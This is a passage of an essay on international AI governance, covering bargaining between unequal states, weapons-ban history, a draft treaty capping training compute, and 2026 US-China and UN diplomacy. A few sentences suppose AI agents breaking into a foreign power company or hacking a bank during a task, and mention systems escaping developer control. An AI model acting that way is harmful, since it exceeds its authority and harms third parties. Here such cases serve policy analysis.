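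Even well-informed states may try to let others pay. If one of the nine refuses to pay, the other eight can still buy the ban for 1.25 each, and if two refuse, the remaining seven can buy it for 1.43 each. But if a third refuses, the price rises to 1.67 each, which is more than the ban is worth to any of those still paying, and there is no ban. This can happen because every state would like to be one of the two that pay nothing. Payment also gives other states a reason to start building something harmful, or to threaten to, so that they too can be paid to stop.

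The legal starting point determines who has to pay. If a rule already protected the nine from this harm, the builder would need their permission to deploy the system. That permission would cost 13.5 and be worth only 10 to the builder, so it would give up the project. In a similar case in trade law, the United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year to keep American cotton subsidies after the World Trade Organization ruled against them in 2008. Brazil could demand money because a rule already existed. States outside the frontier mostly have no such rule for AI, and need the leading states' consent to get one.

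Suppose instead that all ten states can deploy such a system, and that each gains 1 by doing so and harms each of the others by 0.15. The total gain is still 10 and the total harm still 13.5. But each state now gains 1 from its own system and loses 1.35 because of the other nine, so a ban would leave every state 0.35 better off, and no state would need to pay another to agree.

States with equal stakes are still tempted to cheat. A state that secretly deploys its system while the others obey the ban gains 1 and suffers no harm. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. The ban can survive if the others would notice the cheating and respond. If they found out after a year and abandoned the ban, the cheater would lose 0.35 in every later year, so it would be worse off overall after about three years. A government that expects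 to leave office sooner might still cheat.

Equal states also find it easier to agree on what is fair. In *Cooperation in the Unbalanced Commons*, Parson and Zeckhauser (1995) observe that every reasonable principle for dividing pollution cuts assigns identical countries equal shares, whether it is based on population, land or national income. When countries are unequal, their shares depend on the principle used, and each can defend the one that suits it. A worldwide cap on the compute used for training AI would raise this problem. India would do well with shares based on population, while the United States would do better with shares based on present use.

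Parson and Zeckhauser also found one way inequality can help. They modelled two countries, Alpha and Beta, whose pollution harms both, and gave Alpha three times Beta's population. Alpha cuts its pollution further than Beta before any negotiation, because more of the harm falls within its own borders. Total pollution is then lower than if the two countries were the same size. Inequality makes agreement harder once they negotiate, because the best outcome for the two together can leave Beta worse off than no deal.

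The same reasoning applies to AI when a leading state suffers harm from its own companies' products. The United States has many potential victims of AI fraud, so it has some reason to restrain its companies even if no foreign government asks it to. The comparison is limited because Alpha and Beta differ in size, whereas states differ mainly in AI capability. A small state with a frontier developer would suffer little of the harm caused by that developer's products.

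### Unequal arsenals and the weapons that resist rules

The divergence should be sharpest for weapons, since a weapon often benefits its owner through the harm it can do to others. This divergence is the main reason Shereshevsky is doubtful about new treaties on military technology in *International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies*.

The historical record suggests that unequal stakes helped keep the main holders of some weapons out of treaties banning them, but did not stop other states from making those treaties. States concluded a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and another banning cluster munitions in 2008, although some armies had invested far more in these weapons than others. According to Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, the United States, Russia and China, which had invested most heavily,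 have been especially resistant to the bans.

States that hold a technology sometimes accept a ban if they lose little by it. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used one in combat. The US Army reportedly had at least ten laser weapons in development at the time, and most major military powers were believed to have similar programmes. But the ban let armies keep most of what they wanted. Watts notes that the main purpose of these weapons seems to have been to disrupt optical sensors. Armies could also still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, according to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022).

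The six criteria that Watts proposes sort weapons as follows.

| Property | Weapons that tend to resist rules | Weapons that tend to accept them |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Those that reach protected enemies or win wars, such as nuclear weapons | Those of doubtful military value, such as chemical weapons |
| Novelty | Some new weapons, such as early submarines | Other new weapons, such as early biological weapons |
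| Deployment | Those already in wide use, which resist bans more than limits on use | Those not yet in use, such as blinding lasers |
| Medical compatibility | Those whose wounds field hospitals can treat, such as ordinary bullets | Those whose wounds defeat normal treatment, such as fragments that X-rays cannot detect |
| Disruptiveness | Those that upset the military order, such as submarines | Those that leave it largely intact |
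| Notoriety | Those that attract little public disapproval | Those that campaigners have made infamous, such as landmines |

Watts thinks effectiveness may matter most, because states have rarely given up a truly effective weapon for humanitarian reasons. This supports the political argument, since states that hold an effective weapon have the most to lose by giving it up.

Powerful states are often the ones that want to restrict a disruptive weapon, which complicates the argument. Watts finds that states whose power rests on an existing technology have tried to use law to keep rivals from acquiring a newer one, mostly without success. Submarines, for example, threatened Britain's naval supremacy, and repeated efforts to ban them failed. If cheap AI-guided drones threatened expensive warships today, a leading naval power might want limits on them, while poorer states that could afford the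 drones might refuse. Predicting which side a state will take therefore requires considering its older weapons as well as its AI.

The six criteria are better at explaining past cases than at predicting new ones. Watts derived them from the same history they are meant to explain, and does not say how to weigh them. Poison, for example, disrupted political life through assassination, yet states accepted a ban on it. Watts also concedes that politics, culture, religion, timing and even personalities can outweigh a weapon's properties. Holders of a weapon may also reject a complete ban but accept limits on how they use it.

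A year later, *Autonomous weapons* (Watts, 2016) applied the same criteria to these weapons. The results were mixed, but Watts judged meaningful new rules unlikely in the immediate future, especially because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. A state that has a weapon but does not know how useful it will be may prefer not to accept limits on it yet.

### What can bring a holder to accept limits

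In *Cooperation among Asymmetric Countries*, Dong (2012) surveys research on side payments in environmental agreements. Dong finds that payments do little for cooperation among similar countries but often help among unequal ones, though the research supports no general rule. This fits the ten-state example, where payments are useful only if one state has much more to lose from a ban than the others.

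A broad limit on AI could require very large payments. To match private investment in American AI at its 2025 level, the other 190 or so states would each have to pay about $1.5 billion a year on average. Investment is only a crude guide to what a country would lose, and a narrow rule would cost far less than a general halt, but many states could not pay even a small fraction of that amount.

States can also trade concessions on unrelated subjects, a practice called issue linkage. In the ten-state example, suppose the nine could offer the builder access to minerals that it values at 12, and each of them would give up 0.8 to provide it. The builder would give up 10 and receive 12, while each of the others would give up 0.8 to avoid a loss of 1.5. All ten would gain without any cash payment. Parson and Zeckhauser note that when negotiators discuss several issues at once, differences in how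 they value those issues make such trades possible. An inequality that blocks agreement on AI alone could therefore help to produce a wider bargain.

States do seem to negotiate this way. In *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, Mitchell and Keilbach (2001) find that when states all harm one another, they tend to create narrow institutions in which each state's restraint depends on the others'. When the harm runs mostly one way, as when an upstream country pollutes a river, they tend to bring in other issues. But Rabitz warns that suitable trades are not always available and that wider bargains are more complicated to negotiate.

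Linkage can also involve threats. The European Union can threaten to restrict access to its market, and Taiwan and South Korea can threaten to withhold chips and memory. Chad has much less to offer or withhold, so linkage would probably help middle powers more than the poorest states, unless the poorest can bargain as a group.

CNAS argues that armies at war show restraint mainly because they fear retaliation, and that international disapproval has little effect. Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers found with one. In the Second World War, Germany used poison gas extensively, but never against powers that could retaliate in kind.

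This restraint works only if the other side can strike back. In the unequal version of the ten-state example, nine states have no system to deploy in response. Unequal capability therefore makes states want different things and also removes a restraint that can hold between equals.

Retaliation also depends on noticing a violation, which is difficult with software. A missile that chooses its own targets may look the same as one that does not, and CNAS points out that a state could change the software after inspectors leave. One solution is to regulate physical features and behavior that other states can observe. States worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. They could also agree on how autonomous ships must behave near other vessels.

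A state that has a technology may accept limits on it because it fears a catastrophe that would harm itself as well as others. Suppose the system in the ten-state example also has a 2% chance of causing an accident that would inflict a loss of 200 on every state, including the builder. The builder's expected gain falls from 10 to 6, so the other nine states could now secure a ban by paying it 0.67 each. If the chance were above 5%, the builder would do better to abandon the system even without payment.

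However, nobody can calculate such a probability for frontier AI with much confidence, so a builder that wants to continue has the same kind of pretext that Helm described for acid rain. Competition weakens the effect further, because if a rival would build the system anyway, a state that stops gives up the gain and remains exposed to the accident.

A disaster might settle the argument. Trabucco, a specialist in military law at the University of Copenhagen, lists waiting for a first catastrophe to create political will as one of the options for AI weapons. A rule obtained this way would come only after serious harm, and it might still be weak.

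The ten-state example treats each state as a single actor, but the builder's gain of 10 might combine a gain of 14 for a company and its investors with a loss of 4 for everyone else in the country. If those who lose are well organised, their government may accept a limit that lowers national income. Watts credits patient campaigning with making landmines easier to regulate, even though armies found them effective and used them widely.

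Domestic politics can also strengthen resistance to rules, because a few companies with billions at stake usually organise more easily than millions of people who each lose a little. The United States shows both support for rules, in California's frontier AI law, and resistance to them, in the federal government's move towards deregulation.

### Which AI risks these pressures can reach

Each of these pressures probably works for only some AI risks, depending on who suffers the harm and what the holder would have to give up.

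Shared danger seems most likely to lead states to limit AI that helps people make biological weapons and systems that developers might lose control of. An engineered disease could spread from any country to the leading states, so they have a selfish reason to want safeguards. A rule that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen more contagious would also cost its developer little revenue. Slowing the development of more capable systems would cost far more, and doubts about the probability of harm and fear of rivals will probably matter most in that case.

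Leading states have reasons both to support and to oppose limits on cyberattacks. They depend on vulnerable software, and each could retaliate if the other attacked, so they might promise not to attack hospitals. Retaliation does little against a criminal who uses an open-weight model and hides the source of the attack. The leading states also value their own ability to break into foreign systems, so they are more likely to agree on fighting criminals than on restricting their own intelligence agencies.

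Poorer states have less protection against military AI. Two well-armed states may limit weapons that each fears from the other, especially if they can observe violations, but they lack the same reason to limit weapons they would use only against much weaker opponents. AI used in nuclear command is an exception, since an error could destroy the state using it as well as its enemies. But CNAS notes that an adversary probably could not tell whether a state was obeying a limit on such AI.

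Agreement on everyday harms depends heavily on whether voters in the leading states suffer them too. American parents have as much reason as Kenyan parents to want to stop AI from generating sexual images of children, and a safeguard built into a model can protect both. But poor medical advice in Hausa harms few people in California. Nigeria could make better testing a condition of access to its market, or outside donors could pay for the tests. Paying for tests is more realistic than paying for a general limit on AI, because testing a model in one more language costs little compared with training it.

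States find it hardest to agree on how to divide AI's profits and computing power, because a larger share for one state often means a smaller share for another. Fear of catastrophe or retaliation gives a leading state little reason to give up any of its share. It might do so in exchange for electricity, minerals or sites for data centres, which would favour countries that have these resources.

Leading states may also need the others' help. If they wanted to stop criminals anywhere in the world from misusing powerful models, they would need police and regulators in many countries to cooperate. The side payments would then run in the opposite direction, with leading states offering money, training or access to compute in return for enforcement.

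## The view that a few leading states make agreement easier

On this view, concentration also reduces the number of governments that have to agree. A limit on frontier AI would at first require only the United States and China to change much of what they do, though almost two hundred states might have opinions about it. Inspectors would also have relatively few large data centres and chip factories to watch.

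### Why small numbers can help

Some limits work only if every state capable of breaking them complies. Suppose each capable state has a 95% chance of complying in a given year, whatever the others do. Two states would both comply in about 90% of years, but twenty would all comply in only about 36%. Compliance is also easier to check among fewer states. If every state monitors every other, two states form one pair, while twenty form 190.

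In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to provide things that would benefit all their members, because each contribution makes little difference and nobody notices who holds back. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough to pay the whole cost itself. Finding and fixing flaws in widely used software might be an example. If the work cost $2 billion a year and saved American businesses $5 billion, the United States would gain by paying for all of it, even though every other country would benefit for free.

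Few limits on AI development would benefit a single state enough to justify bearing the whole burden alone. But in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), the political scientist Duncan Snidal argued that a few large states could organise and pay for international cooperation together if each gained more from the joint effort than it contributed, even if no other state contributed anything. Many scholars at the time believed that cooperation needed one very powerful state to do this.

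Suppose that a leading state gives up 5 units of benefit by limiting its AI, and that each such limit gives every state, including the one that adopts it, 3 units. A leading state that acts alone loses 2. If two of them act, each receives 6 and gives up 5, so both gain 1, even though some 190 other states receive 6 without giving up anything. Either would do better by cheating while the other held back, since it would receive 3 and give up nothing. The pact therefore lasts only if each expects its own cheating to end the other's restraint. That expectation is more believable with two parties than with fifty, where one defector might hope that the rest would continue without it.

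Rabitz, who expects unequal capacity to divide states over technology, concedes that concentrated resources can help cooperation on other issues. The difference probably lies in who bears the burden. The richest state often gains the most from a shared benefit such as secure software, so it has reason to provide it. A limit on frontier AI most restricts the states that are furthest ahead, and they will accept it only if they also fear the AI that they or their rivals are building.

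### A draft treaty run by two states

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start from that fear. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risk of AI causing human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their draft treaty therefore begins with those two states and tries to bring in the rest.

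The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but any such change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions. The council's members would also pay the whole regular budget, which fits Olson's view that the largest members of a small group usually carry a disproportionate share of its costs.

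The central rules limit the computing operations that a developer can use to train a model.

| Size of training run | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | The state reports the code and data in advance, the developer uses only approved techniques, and American and Chinese inspectors on the site must both approve in writing |
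| More than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Forbidden, with the same possible exemptions |

The ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about three times as much computing as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

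To make the limits enforceable, members would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Running continuously, they would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, so a forbidden run on undeclared chips would be slow. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

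Once the chips are in declared facilities, inspectors would have to establish what the chips are used for. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training with current methods moves far more data between chips than running a finished model does. A data centre with slow connections could serve a chatbot but would struggle to train a new model.

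Better algorithms could defeat these measures. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training and better AI chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

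Every other state could join, but joining would not bring a seat on the council. The council could add members, and could let other governments take part in its discussions without giving them a vote. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need the signatures of an American and a Chinese inspector. In return, Brazil could keep buying AI chips. Member states would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out, and could impose sanctions on a state that tried to build superintelligence. If sanctions failed, they could act to disrupt the project.

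Taiwan needs separate treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

They concede that neither leading state is worried enough to sign such a treaty, and propose that governments start with transparency and work up to the full treaty. The draft is most useful as an estimate of what a strict limit would require. Even with only two states in charge, such a limit would need inspectors in data centres around the world, controls on scientific research and near-universal membership.

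### What the leading states would give up, and for how long

The two leading states could also agree on non-proliferation, which would require them to give up much less. They would keep their most capable AI, accept some norms on its use and stop others from getting it. Verified restrictions, such as those in the draft treaty, would require them to limit themselves as well and let others check their compliance. An international monopoly would require them to close their own programmes and give the most dangerous work to a joint organisation.

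*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares such arrangements and concludes that, for powerful technologies with military uses, non-proliferation combined with norms of use is the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent. This is unsurprising, because it requires the fewest concessions from the states whose consent matters most. But this approach depends on keeping the technology away from others, which open-weight models make difficult.

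A monopoly would remove the race between national programmes, but it would give both governments a reason to compete for control of the joint organisation, because whoever controlled it would control the strongest AI in the world. Both would also worry about where its computers were located and what would happen if the host country seized them. Scher and colleagues leave a jointly monitored project for later, and treat it as one of the conditions under which states might lift the limits.

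*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines when a government asked to stop frontier AI development could resume it. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training compute, and that a few states with weaker but still significant capabilities have not joined. In this scenario, no state can switch off another's chips, so signatories comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke adds that a good reputation is worth more if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states without it. If they do, the states without advanced AI would help hold the leading states to their promises, even without a vote on the terms.

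The arms control and environmental treaties that Finke reviewed mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early, and none sets out conditions that would end the whole agreement. For AI, the gains from resuming development might be enormous, so signatories would be under constant pressure to decide that the danger had passed.

Every simple way of ending a cap has a drawback. If the cap expired on a fixed date, companies could spend the final months preparing to race. A council of experts could decide when AI was safe enough, but a government more worried about unemployment than extinction might reject its decision. Finke recommends a fixed period, with a new organisation created at the start to set the conditions for relaxing the cap afterwards. A signatory could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

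The four-month notice period is based on how long a data centre takes to build. If an outsider bought enough chips to match the signatories and began to build, the signatories would need to be free of the agreement before the outsider finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. That notice period is short for a treaty, as around seven in ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites have longer ones.

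The leading states might well disagree about how long the notice period should be. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that gap survived the pause and the United States then withdrew, China would have four months to prepare while still seven months behind. China therefore has reason to want longer notice, and the United States has reason to keep it short.

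### Contacts between Washington and Beijing in 2026

The two governments have so far agreed to much less. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Roytburg (2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*) reported that officials had held a first session of AI talks by late September, although Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public.

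Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

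These commitments require very little of either government. They include no promise to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. Two days before the leaders met again in November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A warning channel could still prevent a crisis. If an AI agent in an American test broke into a Chinese power company, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack.

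After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent's wording leaves the scope unclear. In the same sentence, he applied the principle to "any military decisions" but ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions". The broad reading would require a person to be involved each time a drone picked a target, while the narrow one would let a general approve an offensive and leave thousands of targets to software. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

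Competition continued that week. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department had tightened controls on advanced chips three days before the meeting, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but Ng (2026) describes chips and export controls as unresolved in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

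The optimistic view therefore has some support. Two governments went from signing nothing to agreeing on an incident channel in about four months, which is fast for diplomacy. But they have agreed only on things that leave each free to build whatever it likes, and neither has yet given up anything it values in order to cooperate.

### Companies that ask for limits

Some people who build frontier AI have asked for more than this. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call.

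Amodei became more specific in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors.

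Sacks may be right about the effect, but a company can also sincerely want a limit that it would not adopt alone. Scher and colleagues report that Musk said he joined the race partly because it would happen without him. A developer in that position loses by slowing down alone but might gain from a law that slowed everyone.

The same problem arises between countries. If an American law delayed each new generation of models by 60 to 90 days, three or four such delays would use up the seven-month lead over China that Finke assumes, unless China did something similar. If the slowdown applied only to American companies, the United States would therefore eventually have to get China's agreement or accept losing its lead.

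### Two rivals or twenty partners

The number of parties matters less than how much they trust one another. In the earlier example, two states that each had a 95% chance of complying both did so in about 90% of years. Twenty close partners would all comply about as often if each had a 99.5% chance. Two rivals are easier to bring into negotiations, but their agreement ends if either one withdraws.

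Rivals also care about who gains more. Suppose a pact is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China. Both would gain, but an American president who sees every Chinese gain as a future threat may refuse because the pact leaves China 2 further ahead. Snidal found in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that such worries obstruct cooperation most when there are only two states. When there are more, a state that refuses a good bargain falls behind the others that accept it. Snidal's work thus supports both sides, because a small group can organise itself more easily but rivalry is worst in a group of exactly two.

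The draft treaty shows how hard it could be to agree on terms. It would take away the American lead in AI, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. It would also restrict research on better AI chips, which would preserve China's greatest weakness. China might accept this restriction in exchange for chipmaking equipment, but the draft requires the council's consensus for such transfers, so the United States could block any of them.

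### What inspectors can and cannot tell apart

A tank looks different from a tractor, but the same chips can run a chatbot for customers and select targets for an army. Vaynman and Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that if inspectors cannot tell a technology's civilian and military uses apart from outside, they need to look more closely. But if the technology is also used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, a closer look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. A state may then refuse inspections even if it intends to comply.

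AI has both properties. An inspector who could read everything on a data centre's machines might learn a bank's customer records, a company's training methods and a navy's plans, while one who could see only the electricity meter would learn almost nothing about what the machines were for.

Scher and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by proposing to limit the size of training runs. Inspectors would then need to establish how much training took place, but not what the model will be used for. They would still need some access to military and intelligence data centres. The draft agreement allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

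Once a model exists, compliance is much harder to check, because inspectors have to find out how people use it. The understanding that Bessent described in November is a promise about use. Nobody can tell from outside whether an officer considered a target or simply pressed a button, so either government could break the promise without the other noticing. A limit on large training runs would require both countries to give up far more, but they would have a better chance of verifying it.

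### Capability outside the two governments

Governments would sign the pact, but companies own most of the chips and employ most of the people who know how to use them. A state can bind its companies by law. As Scher and colleagues point out, the United States passed a statute in 1998 applying the Chemical Weapons Convention to its industry. AI companies are richer and more important to the economy than most chemical firms were, and some supply the armed forces, so they could lobby hard against a similar law. The recent calls for a slowdown suggest that the companies would be divided over one.

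Open-weight models present a different problem, because no government can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the training limit in their proposed treaty by mid-2025, and many of these were free to download. The treaty would let people keep using such models and forbid only large amounts of further training, which could stop the frontier from advancing.

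This makes Chinese policy especially important. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and Roytburg describes Beijing as using them to court the rest of the world. A pact that stopped their release would protect other countries from criminals who misuse them, but it would also take away the cheapest advanced AI available to those countries. China would also lose a source of influence.

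A pact between the United States and China might also cover only the dangers those two states fear, and leave out everyday harms in other countries. Both have an interest in staying ahead of everyone else, so they could present a non-proliferation agreement as a safety measure and use it to protect their markets. Other states would benefit if the agreement did prevent a catastrophe, but they would have to trust the leading states' claim that the restrictions were necessary.

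### How long the advantage of small numbers lasts

The case for an agreement between two states weakens as others catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that, if the two stopped, another country or company would take a couple of years to reach them, assuming nobody enforced the limit elsewhere. Denying chips to outsiders would lengthen that period, since few firms make the best ones. An outsider that already had the chips could move much faster, because a frontier data centre can take as little as four months to build.

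Falling computing requirements set another deadline. If they fall threefold each year, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train now would take about 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. Sixteen chips in an undeclared building could then train it in roughly a week. If requirements fell tenfold each year, the same reduction would take two years. A single invention could bring the deadline forward. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth around two years of progress. The research restrictions in their treaty are meant to delay the deadline, but they are the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

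The window for a pact between only two states is therefore probably closer to two years than to ten. It may be shorter for capabilities that open-weight models already have, and longer for those that require the largest data centres. Chips that could report their own use would make checking less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect adequate versions to take two to five years to develop, and by then several more countries may need to sign.

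## The view that all states must share in making the rules

A pact on AI between the United States and China would leave some 190 other governments living with terms they had no part in writing. Supporters of wide participation think this would be unfair, because those who bear the consequences of a rule should have a say in it. They also think it would not work, because the leading states need markets, materials and cooperation that others control. The fairness argument gives Barbados a strong claim to be heard, even though it has little to withhold. The practical argument favours states such as the Netherlands, where ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

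### Bound by a rule, or affected by it

International law already lets a state refuse a treaty. According to the legitimacy argument, states should also share in making the rules, because a state can suffer from a rule it never accepted. Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop selling advanced chips to everyone else. Brazil would have no duties under the agreement, but its universities would still lose access to the chips. A state can also suffer from the lack of a rule. If no law makes developers test AI agents before release, an agent could drain the accounts of a bank in Barbados without its developer having broken any obligation to that country.

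The broader standard, which political theorists call the all-affected principle, is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Its weakness is that it has no obvious limit. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that, applied consistently, it would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. That sounds less absurd for frontier AI than for most subjects, since the same few models reach nearly every country. But the principle does not settle how much say each party should have. In the UN General Assembly, Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has the same vote as India. Citizens also have a voice through their government's vote only if the government listens to them.

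Okolo and Raji make a more practical case by describing a cycle in which countries that lead in AI attract money and talent, use both to shape technical standards and ethical principles, and profit from the result. Companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu take part in this cycle directly, because other countries have to work with whatever these companies build.

Different drafters produce different rules. The African Union adopted an AI strategy in 2024 after consulting dozens of experts from the continent. Its drafters counted electronic waste, data centres' demand for water, and the loss of native knowledge and cultural identity among the risks of AI. Okolo and Raji connect the environmental concerns to Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil, much of it caused by foreign companies. Drafters in California would probably not have started with these concerns. The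 strategy shows what African governments would bring to a negotiation, but because it is non-binding, it does not show what they could win.

The further charge that leading states write rules to protect their advantage is harder to prove, because most existing texts on AI are non-binding soft law, which protects little. The charge better fits proposals for strict limits, such as the draft treaty that would let the United States and China veto other countries' access to chips.

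Natorski points out that although international frameworks on AI have multiplied, only a few states take part continuously in the most important ones. More forums can make participation harder for a small foreign ministry, which has to staff each of them. Companies and campaigners who attend don't make up for an absent government, because governments keep the final decision. Natorski also finds that texts from the UN, the OECD and other bodies present the arrival of AI as inevitable. A state that joins after others have accepted that premise can argue about how to manage AI, but it will struggle to ask whether its schools need it at all.

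### What states outside the frontier ask for

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A later UN count, reported in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), put the number of leaders who mentioned AI at 135.

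States outside the frontier want safety, but they also want computing power, money, training and a vote. These requests depend on one another. A vote on a testing standard is of little use to a delegation that cannot judge the standard, and trained engineers tend to emigrate if they lack computers to work on. Many of these states are also new to the subject. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres as the source for the figure that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before.

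### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN brought these demands together at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a multilateral AI risk management framework. allAfrica lists its proposed contents:

- shared safety measures, with clear safeguards and standards
- common approaches to testing
- basic transparency requirements
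- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put these into practice

Guterres wants governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). So far it is a list of headings, with no thresholds and no institution to run it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that, the day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that the Global Dialogue gives every country a voice, and again urged common baselines for frontier systems.

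Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said yes, and wanted it to be "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a frontier developer should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank.

The right to cut off a model would be useful if a hospital's chatbot began giving dangerous advice after an update. The government could order the provider to stop serving customers in Barbados without waiting for an investigation abroad. But the government would need a backup, because every business that relied on the model would lose it at once. The switch would not help the hacked bank if the agent ran on a server in Virginia for a customer in Spain. The developer, or whoever runs the server, would have to shut the agent down. Open-weight models are even harder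 to stop because the developer can't control copies that other people have downloaded. So the demand for compensation may matter more to Barbados than the switch, because it would give developers a reason to prevent attacks that Barbados cannot stop.

Participants also proposed that countries in the same region share pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, so that each has at least some computing power. Governments, companies and charitable foundations would jointly set up the pools. The summit's final call to action urged more investment in the Global South's AI capacity, and Guterres has separately proposed a global fund for it.

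A shared pool of a thousand Nvidia H100 chips would cost roughly $31 million at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, before buildings and electricity. A regional development bank could afford that. The pool could run open-weight models for many public services, adapt them to local languages and test them. But even if no chip ever stood idle, it would take about three years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that mark a frontier model under California's law. Shared pools would therefore help states use and evaluate AI without bringing them to the frontier. The chips would also still come mostly from an American company, under American export rules.

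### What states can withhold

States outside the frontier have several things that AI companies or leading states need, and could supply them only on conditions.

| What a state controls | Examples of holders | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | European Union, India, Brazil | Local users lose the service, and a company can leave a small market |
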